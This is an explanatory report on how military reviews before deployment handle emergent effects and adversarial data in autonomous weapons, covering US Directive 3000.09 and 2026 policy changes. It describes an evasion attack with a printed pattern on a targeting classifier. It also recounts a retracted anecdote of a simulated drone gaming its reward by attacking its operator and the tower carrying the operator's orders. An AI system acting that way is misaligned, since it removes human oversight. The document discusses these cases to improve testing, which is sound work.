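# Emergent effects and adversarial data in military autonomous systems, and what reviews before deployment must cover

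## The systems, the reviews and the two kinds of failure

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Warships have carried such weapons since the 1970s, in the form of radar-guided guns that detect an incoming missile and fire on it faster than a crew could. Newer designs add computer vision, software that picks out vehicles or people in camera images, which widens the range of targets and possible mistakes.

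Before armed forces give a new weapon to troops, they test it, their lawyers review it, and for some weapons senior officials must also approve it. Two kinds of failure are hard to catch this way. The first comes from emergent effects, which are behaviours that arise from interactions among a system's parts, other systems, people and surroundings, and that no part shows alone. Tests of single components tend to miss them. The second comes from adversarial data, which an opponent has altered, planted or staged to make a system misread its situation. Tests tend to miss this kind of failure unless they include an inventive opponent.

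### One drone, from sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case, an army sends out a drone to destroy mobile rocket launchers. Before launch, an operator loads a mission file that specifies the class of target, a square area ten kilometres on a side, a forty-minute time window, and a list of places the drone must not strike. After launch, nobody approves the individual attacks.

The drone carries a daylight camera, an infrared camera, a satellite-navigation receiver and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. The cameras record the ground below as grids of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The receiver computes a position from the timing of satellite signals. Every later step works on these measurements and has no other access to the ground.

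Next comes the classifier, a trained model. It is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train it on images that people have labelled "launcher", "lorry", "bus" and so on, rather than writing rules for what a launcher looks like. They run the images through the function, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this many times over the whole collection, then freeze the parameters and load the model onto the drone. In flight, the model takes a new image and returns a score for each label, say 0.93 for launcher, 0.05 for lorry and 0.02 for all other labels combined. These scores can be read as probabilities only if engineers have checked them against real outcomes, and only for images that resemble those in the collection.

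The decision step is usually plain, hand-written software. In this drone it orders an attack if the launcher score stays at 0.90 or above for two seconds, the target lies inside the square, the clock is within the window and no protected place lies within 200 metres. "Decision" here means only that list of comparisons. The step uses the scores, the position, the clock, the map, the mission file and any messages from other drones.

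Then guidance software steers the drone towards the target, using live images to hold the aim point, and a fuze sets off the warhead. An operator could still call off the attack in the last seconds if the drone has a radio link and nobody is jamming it.

### Two failures in the same drone

Suppose the army sends two of these drones, and they exchange scores by radio so that one can help when trees block the other's view. The software on each drone treats every incoming message as a new and independent observation. Both drones pass over a farm lorry loaded with pipes. Each camera alone gives a launcher score of 0.60 (odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5), which is far below the threshold.

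The first drone sends its score. The second multiplies the two odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.69. This step is sound if launchers and lorries were equally likely to begin with, since the two looks at 0.60 are independent. But the second drone then sends its 0.69 back, and the first multiplies again, although that figure already includes its own evidence. Its odds rise to about 3.4, a score of 0.77. The next message raises the second drone's score to 0.88, and the one after that raises the first drone's to 0.96. The first drone attacks the lorry. Neither camera has recorded anything new since the exchange began, and either drone flying alone would have passed over the lorry, so the attack is an emergent effect of the exchange.

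Suppose a drone is operating alone, and the enemy has captured a similar one and worked out a printed pattern that raises the launcher score. Enemy soldiers drape a tarpaulin printed with it over a parked bus, hoping to waste the army's munitions or cause an atrocity they can publicise. The camera works and the model computes the score exactly as its parameters specify, but the result is 0.97 and the drone attacks the bus. This use of adversarial data is called an evasion attack. An opponent might instead tamper with the training images or broadcast false satellite signals.

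Both cases differ from an ordinary malfunction, in which a part stops working as built, as when water seeps into the camera housing and blurs the image. They also differ from the usual kind of coding error. If a programmer swaps latitude and longitude in the check on the square, the code departs from its specification, and a colleague can find the fault by reading that line.

Distribution shift more closely resembles adversarial data. The term covers any difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, as when engineers train the classifier on summer fields and the army flies it over snow. The patterned tarpaulin also differs from the training data, but an opponent chose it to defeat the drone. Testers can fly over snow, count the errors and expect roughly the same rate next winter. An opponent looks for inputs on which the model fails and changes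 them once the army has adapted, so an average error rate from ordinary trials is a poor guide to what the opponent can achieve.

The boundary of emergent effects is less clear. Before anyone notices the two-drone loop, each drone meets its own specification, and the fault exists only in the pair. Once an engineer notices it, the loop is simply a design error, and she can stop the double counting by tagging each message with its origin.

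Official categories do not settle how to classify these failures. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines failure by its result, a loss of intended function, and lists causes as different as coding errors, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. It requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" but does not define the phrase. In *AI and International Security*, Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research sorts risks by origin instead. She distinguishes unintended safety risks that stem from the limits of the technology, deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts, and the risks of people working with machines. She adds that these risks reinforce one another.

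In the hypothetical drone example, a pattern that scores 0.97 from every angle and in every light may be hard to make. Against two drones, the enemy needs a pattern that scores only 0.60, because the loop then raises the score. Separate trials could easily miss this. Testers who try the cruder tarpaulin against one drone see it fail. Testers who fly two drones over ordinary lorries, which score perhaps 0.20, see the loop push that score towards zero, since multiplying odds below one makes them smaller, and would record this as an improvement.

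### When the wrong output is a strike

An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also counts collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Whether an engagement is unintended therefore depends on what people intended, and only partly on the classifier's accuracy. The drone can label a launcher correctly and still cause an unintended engagement if the blast kills families next door, and it can mislabel a lorry outside the permitted square without doing any harm.

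If the model mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher, it will make about five such mistakes in a campaign where the drone passes over 5,000 lorries. On an unarmed surveillance drone, an analyst would see the mistakes as wrong boxes on a screen and could look again. On the armed drone, each mistake would lead to an attack that no one could undo. Copies of the drone also share the same parameters, so a pattern that works against one is likely to work against the whole fleet.

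Under the Pentagon's definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The mission requirement matters because a drone that never fires would never hit the wrong target but would be useless to the army. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable levels", but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

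### Three checks before deployment

Test and evaluation consists of trials, simulation and analysis, both during development and under realistic conditions of use. In the United States, the military service that owns the weapon tests it. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees standards for realistic trials. Testers gather evidence on whether the weapon does what its designers intended, including when an enemy interferes, and how often it fails. To test the drone, they would fly it over launchers, lorries and decoys and count its errors.

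In a legal review, a state examines whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party but conducts them under its own rules. The military services arrange them, and the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates those for weapons that need senior approval. The lawyers assess whether forces could use the weapon as intended within the law of war. The answer can depend on where forces use it, since a drone that is lawful over an empty desert may be unlawful over a market town.

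The third check is policy approval. For certain autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense requires a senior review before formal development and another before fielding (release for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both reviews, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. They ask whether the department should accept this weapon in this role, and in particular whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They base the first approval on the design, test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that lawyers have finished their review.

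A weapon can pass one of the three checks and fail another, but the checks are not independent, because lawyers and senior officials rely heavily on what the testers found. If no trial put two drones over a lorry full of pipes, the lawyers won't know about any error the drones make in that situation when they assess the weapon, and neither will the under secretaries when they decide whether to approve it.

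Risks also remain after approval, and some Pentagon teams seem unsure whether anyone will monitor their systems once deployed. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects under way. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey included tools as well as weapons.

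### Which systems count

A weapon's classification determines which checks apply. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It needs no senior review. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can intervene. It counts as autonomous, but some defensive uses are exempt from senior review.

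The hypothetical drone is autonomous because its operator named a class of target and let the software choose the launcher. It would have been semi-autonomous if the operator had marked one launcher on a screen and let the drone home in on it. The Department of Defense states explicitly that neither a general class of target nor a particular model of tank is a "specific target group".

States have been working towards a similar dividing line at the United Nations, through a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. It would cover the drone. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026)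 reported that in November 2026 states gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Real weapons are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) collects several cases. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, reportedly able to find and attack targets with no operator involved. Some analysts drew the same conclusion about the Turkish Kargu-2 from a UN report on its use in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes it. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. A weapon may also change class in flight. The article gives the hypothetical case of a swarm sent against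 a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive's current wording leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks. That wording may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

The stricter rules do not cover decision aids or unarmed systems. A decision aid recommends a target to a person, who then chooses whether to attack. An unarmed drone only watches or carries, and the Pentagon directive excludes it. Both can run the same classifier as an armed drone and fail in the same ways, but any use of force still depends on a person, who may not catch the error. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software chain that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and times the strike should count as a weapon system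 in its own right. This would bring some of what is now treated as decision support under the stricter rules.

People who study or run these reviews disagree about whether the reviews can deal with emergent effects and adversarial data. Advocates of rigorous review say that demanding tests, legal scrutiny and senior approval before fielding can reduce the risk of unintended engagement to an acceptable level. Advocates of faster approval reply that delay endangers troops too and that forces learn from use. The September 2026 counter-drone memorandum described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* is closer to their view, since it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay and permits interim approvals. Others say no review can make certain systems predictable enough to approve, and Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants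 a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

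## The case for rigorous review before deployment

Advocates of rigorous review argue that people can look for the causes of emergent effects and adversarial data before fielding a weapon, and that limits built into the weapon can contain much of the harm from causes nobody found. This argument does not require testers to foresee every failure.

In the hypothetical example of the two drones, their exchange of scores leads to an attack on a farm lorry. A reviewer who knows that the drones share scores can ask what happens when both start at 0.60, and an engineer can answer with a simple simulation of the messages. After the engineer stops the double counting, a second run gives a steady 0.69, well below the threshold.

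Testing for the patterned tarpaulin takes more work because an enemy chooses the pattern. The army can have a team play the enemy with, for example, a copy of the drone, a printer and six weeks. If the team finds a pattern that raises a bus's score above 0.90, designers can change the weapon, or officials can refuse to approve it for places where buses run. If the team finds nothing, an enemy with a year to try may still succeed, but officials will know more about how much effort the attack takes.

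The limits in the mission file reduce harm even from failures that nobody foresaw. A drone restricted to one warhead, forty minutes and a square that civilians have left can do only limited damage, whatever goes wrong with its scores. This is probably the strongest part of the case because it depends least on foresight. It does assume that the limits hold, and an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals could corrupt the position that the software compares with the square.

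Gallego (2026), an Arizona senator and Marine Corps veteran, argued in a letter to the defence secretary that opponents have a motive to cause American weapons to kill allied troops or local civilians, because the host country may then restrict US bases or overflights. A hastily fielded weapon would make such an incident easier to cause.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon put this approach into writing in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive bans no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. But some small changes of wording matter for the two kinds of failure discussed here.

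The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and the 2023 version repeats them almost word for word. Both lists also include enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. That could cover tampering with training images, but neither list mentions training data.

The 2012 text required testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour "resulting from the effects of complex operational environments" on the weapon. The 2023 text keeps the requirement but drops the quoted phrase. The change matters for cases like the two-drone loop, which arises when two fairly simple machines exchange messages over an ordinary lorry. A tester could have argued that the 2012 wording excluded this loop. The 2023 wording covers it but doesn't specify where testers should look for such behaviour.

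Both versions require weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", opponents who change their methods in response. In 2012 the Department of Defense promised that testing and training would "ensure" this. In 2023 it loosened the promise to "sufficient confidence", but broadened the standard by including in the policy section adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The looser promise is more honest, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform against an inventive opponent. But someone has to decide which countermeasures are realistic, and a test team may dismiss one that an enemy later uses successfully.

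The 2012 text dealt with loss of control of the weapon to unauthorised parties, as when a drone is hijacked. In 2023 the Department of Defense broadened this to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Soldiers who drape a tarpaulin over a bus interfere with the drone without taking control of it.

The 2023 text also added a requirement that weapons using AI be designed to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", so they have to try printed patterns only if the requirements name them. Otherwise, a drone could fail against every pattern the enemy prints and still pass. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that are not AI. The directive ties such requirements for the AI to the Pentagon's ethical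 principles, which include reliability and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. It leaves guidance on how to test AI to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

The newer text also provides for problems that tests miss. Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in use, and that a monitoring regime is in place to catch changes in the surroundings, the data inputs and the way forces use the weapon. The 2012 text had neither requirement. The newer text also counts a prototype in operational use as fielded, so a military service cannot avoid review by keeping the label "prototype".

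### Two rounds of approval

All US weapons go through testing and management review. The Department of Defense said in 2023 that for some autonomous weapons the directive "requires something more", namely the senior review.

Suppose the army wants to develop the launcher-hunting drone. It sends a request to the under secretary for policy, who needs the agreement of the research under secretary and the vice chairman, so any of the three can stop the project. A working group supports them, with members from the testing office, the General Counsel's office, the joint staff and other parts of the department.

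At this stage, the Department of Defense's 2023 rules require the three officials to consider other requirements as well as the scope for human judgment. The drone must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. The drone's design and the army's plan for using it must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, a point missing from the 2012 checklist.

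The officials also check the test plan, which has to cover "possible adversary actions" to a standard that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. An advocate of review would put most weight on this check. The officials can refuse a plan that leaves out pairs of drones or printed tarpaulins, even though the directive mentions neither, and they can do so while changes are still easy to make.

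In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and plans are no longer enough. The system must already have gone through realistic trials that included possible enemy action. Operators must have suitable training and a display they can readily understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off. A person does not have to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, notes that requiring human judgment is not the same as requiring a human in the loop, so the hypothetical drone could pass.

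Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended this exemption to supervised weapons that protect drones and crewless vessels, and to networked defensive weapons located away from what they protect. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack, are also exempt. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and the department's purchasing rules must require a written record of why the exemption applies.

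The wider exemption for networked defence means fewer networked weapons now need review by senior officials. This is a problem for advocates of review because these weapons are good candidates for emergent effects.

The 2023 text also omits a 2012 Department of Defense requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft be unable to choose new targets by themselves if their radio link failed. However, a drone built to pick its own targets once jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally still need senior review.

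### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone in a simulated test. He said the software earned points for destroying air-defence missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. Since a forbidden strike earned nothing, he said, the software attacked the operator. After further training penalised that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

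The story spread widely, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real weapon behaves.

Advocates of review can read the hypothetical simulation as an argument for testing, although many people took it as a warning about autonomous weapons. Had it taken place, the designers would have learned that they had rewarded the wrong thing, and no one would have been hurt. Tests are meant to find dangerous behaviour before deployment, so reviewers should worry more about a programme whose tests never find anything alarming.

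That reply is sound but incomplete. Finding a fault shows only that the test could detect that particular fault, not how many others remain. The discovery also helps only if someone acts on it properly. In Hamilton's story, the designers blocked one behaviour without changing the incentive behind it, and the software reached the same reward by another route. The argument would be much stronger with a real case in which testers found something similar and officials then stopped or redesigned the weapon, but the Pentagon has published little that would let outsiders identify one.

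### Waivers and missing reviews

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects to the directive's waiver. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version listed three officials who could request this, joined by "and". The 2023 version lists four, joined by "or", so a request from one is enough. The 2012 version also barred waiving the legal review, but the 2023 version dropped that restriction.

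The second change does less damage than it seems to, because the waiver covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive still require weapons testing and legal review. But a waiver lets the army skip having senior officials check whether the testers and lawyers did their work properly, which may be the check it most needs when it is in a hurry.

Congress has since required the department to notify it of every waiver, under a provision of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The notice must follow within 30 days and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Because the notice comes after the decision, it cannot stop a bad waiver, but officials may think harder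 before signing if they know legislators will read their reasons.

The other objection is that the senior review may have little effect in practice. In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, the Pentagon stated that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That statement is consistent with three explanations. Defenders can answer that US forces were then buying weapons that did not need senior review, such as missiles that home in on a target an operator has chosen. The military services may also have dropped designs that would have triggered a review, in which case the directive worked even though no review took place. Or they may have avoided review by classifying borderline weapons as semi-autonomous.

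A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", Bloomberg News reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If so, few weapons may have needed senior review so far. But according to the targeting doctrine described in the same article, US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". That would give reviewers far more work than they have publicly been shown to handle.

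DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department had largely not disclosed how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Legislators may know more, because a 2024 law requires the department to report to Congress annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. However, AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* notes that the department may put part of each report in a classified annex. Lawfare points out that the 2026 defence act also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis. The public cannot tell from any of this whether a senior review has ever changed a weapon.

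A Government Accountability Office audit of ten military AI projects gives a partial view of the work below the senior level. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, KJZZ reported. The group that helps teach those guidelines was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The survey did not show whether any of the ten projects was subject to senior review. Still, the under secretaries depend on project staff who know what to test for, and those staff told the auditors they needed more access to expertise.

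### Calls for stronger technical content

Some reformers accept review as the right tool but want to change what it covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, took this position in April 2026. Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues made a related argument in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). They hold that weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions bring their own risks, including poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, and that existing rules do not distinguish these weapons from older autonomous ones. They think high-level policy alone cannot deal with such risks, and they want regulators to define the weapons by how they behave and to involve AI researchers at every stage of writing and applying the rules.

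The phrase "robust according to design requirements" is an obvious one to tighten first. For the launcher drone, a stricter rule could require the army to report the worst result from two, four and eight drones sharing scores, the best pattern its own attackers found, and how long they took to find it. The under secretaries would then see the conditions under which the drone fails as well as its average error rate. The rule would need regular revision, because an enemy can try anything the required tests omit. It would also need people who can judge the results, and the audit suggests that the Pentagon is short of them.

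A tighter rule could build on the existing directive. According to Just Security, the directive's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. This suggests that part of the work is to define more clearly which weapons must be reviewed.

### The directive since June 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No reissued text had been found by 4 December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one and presumably still applies. An unpublished revision is possible, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to Bloomberg News. Congress should at least hear of any change, because the law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

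The memorandum does not settle whether the update will weaken the review. The White House calls in it for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and other 2026 orders put more emphasis on speed. But the memorandum also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is stricter than a test against design requirements. It also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and plans a national security test range for AI, if money is available. An update that applied the memorandum's definition of robustness to weapons would meet part of the reformers' demand.

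Gallego thought the 90-day limit was too short to analyse the risks properly. He asked the defence secretary how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether the department's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to the issue of civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive or waive parts of it, and other senators want to take some of that control away. The proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would set requirements in law for the review and verification of autonomous weapons, and would also establish a policy of "maximizing autonomy". A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous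 Weapons Rules* (2026).

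## The case for faster approval and learning in use

Advocates of faster approval argue that delay also kills people and that reviewers seldom count those deaths. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said in November 2025 that if troops died "because we took too long" to equip them, "we have failed", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems*.

Recent losses strengthen the case for faster approval. Scripps News reported in *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026) that cheap Iranian drones killed US troops during the first seven months of the 2026 war with Iran, and that US forces used up hundreds of expensive interceptors against Iranian missiles and drones. The article does not name any weapon awaiting approval that would have saved those troops. Autonomous machines can also take over dangerous jobs, which soldiers must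 do until the machines arrive. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told CTC at West Point about earlier work on machines that would keep soldiers out of danger during breaching, the task of forcing a way through enemy obstacles.

Suppose that drones kill two soldiers a month at a base and that a new interceptor would halve the toll. A six-month delay for review would then lead to six deaths that the interceptor would have prevented. If the interceptor's worst flaw would kill thirty people, the review must cut the chance of that accident by more than 20 percentage points to prevent more deaths than the delay causes. An advocate of speed would say that reviewers should at least have to make this calculation. The result depends heavily on the inputs, and the delay would cause no deaths at a base that nobody attacks.

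Advocates also doubt that testers can imitate a determined enemy. They consider a team with six weeks to test printed patterns a poor substitute for an enemy who can experiment along a whole front and whose soldiers' lives depend on the result. By the time officials read the team's report, the enemy may be using a method the team never tried. Advocates argue that an army learns which tricks matter by fielding a few drones early and changing them often.

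### How fast the drone war changes

The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, estimated in summer 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO*, a Romanian report on an analysis by the journalist David Axe, gives this estimate and also quotes the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who put the usual cycle at a few months and the shortest at a few weeks. At Bendett's rates, an enemy would change its methods between two and thirteen times during a six-month review.

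Axe's own example is Ukraine's response to fog. In early November 2025 Russian vehicles broke through near the city of Pokrovsk in dense fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to a significant share of its drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to 4 by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras for the slowdown, although Russian casualties in December were also very high.

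Jet-powered attack drones, which are harder to intercept, are a newer case. Russia launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and Ukraine's overall interception rate fell. Nearly half of the jet drones were getting through at the start of the summer. By early December Ukraine was stopping 77.4 per cent of them, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures reported in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026).

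Most of these changes involve engines, cameras and radio frequencies, so they are weaker evidence of how fast either side changes targeting software. A new software model needs no factory and could in principle reach the front sooner than a new engine. One recent change did involve autonomy. Russia added another autonomous navigation system to its jet-powered Geran-4, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

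Ukraine's experience also complicates the case against delay. Ukraine has been approving two or three new drone models a day in 2026, by Kryzhanivska's count, while Russia has picked the most effective designs and built them in bulk. Fast approval did not stop the jet drones from getting through in June. Harasym and colleagues blame military and political leaders for failing to anticipate the drones, and say that manufacturers still had to refine and mass-produce new interceptors. At a forum in Kyiv in September, Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said that "whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive". But according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, she proposed having engineers forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. Test teams would benefit from such forecasts as much as designers would.

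### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of equipment that detects, jams or shoots down drones. The memorandum requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and commanders to weigh it alongside the risk of using the equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his promise that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

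ExecutiveGov reported that, under the memorandum, an official who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. When testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can use the equipment while others finish the paperwork. Officials must also use approvals and test results from other services and federal agencies when commanders face the same threat.

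The Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four sources of delay: permission to operate on military networks, access to radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.

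That list does not include the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone weapons are probably exempt from that review anyway, because they are supervised and defend staffed bases. Advocates of faster approval have good evidence that approvals can take months, but not that the senior review causes the delay.

Hegseth kept other safeguards, including equipment testing and legal review of weapons. According to the release, the memorandum does not change existing rules on the use of counter-drone systems, authorise anyone to break the law, or permit compromises to public or troop safety. The department also says it will count a purchase as a success only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely. However, some of the existing counter-drone rules were already fairly permissive. *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith,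 2026) reports that guidance from December 2025 let base commanders act against drones beyond the base boundary.

A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, no longer gives a deputy general counsel a role in helping to coordinate fielding reviews. It also sends completed legal reviews to the General Counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The lawyers' ten days begin only when they have the information they need, so a lawyer could first insist on a missing trial, but she might hesitate if she expects the task force to record her request as a delay.

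Whether safety reviews cover emergent effects and adversarial data depends largely on what "testing" and "material change" mean. If two interceptors can exchange data, testing each one separately may show low risk but miss a feedback loop between them. When an enemy invents a new adversarial pattern, the interceptor has not changed, so an official could reasonably decide that no new safety review is due, even though the old results no longer reflect the danger.

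### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Two days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous systems across the armed forces. Project Agincourt, a one-year effort under Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing for the command. West ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief. Hegseth said the military would test the systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

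West and Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it drops, MeriTalk reported. They promised not to declare systems "ready on paper", since commanders must be able to use them in combat. This standard is demanding in one respect, because a weapon can meet every written requirement and still fail in the field. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

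The armed forces would test systems while deploying them. The National Law Review predicts that the Pentagon's unmanned-systems office will handle development testing, and that a joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. Putting testers and users together should shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it also means people under pressure to deploy a weapon help decide whether it is ready.

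Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memorandum of 30 November sets the latest deadlines for the command. Agincourt was to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, and must confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

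Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon needs Congress to create a new unified command. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise one by law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate would have to confirm its commander and the wider budget and buying powers may need legislation.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

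The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine points towards faster decisions as well as faster purchases. A person normally initiates an action today, but the doctrine envisions systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

The same document warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. It says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines for AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. The doctrine describes a possible future and does not approve any weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the military moves to human monitoring, a person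 will have less time to stop a mistaken strike, so more will depend on what testers find before deployment.

### What combat reveals, and when

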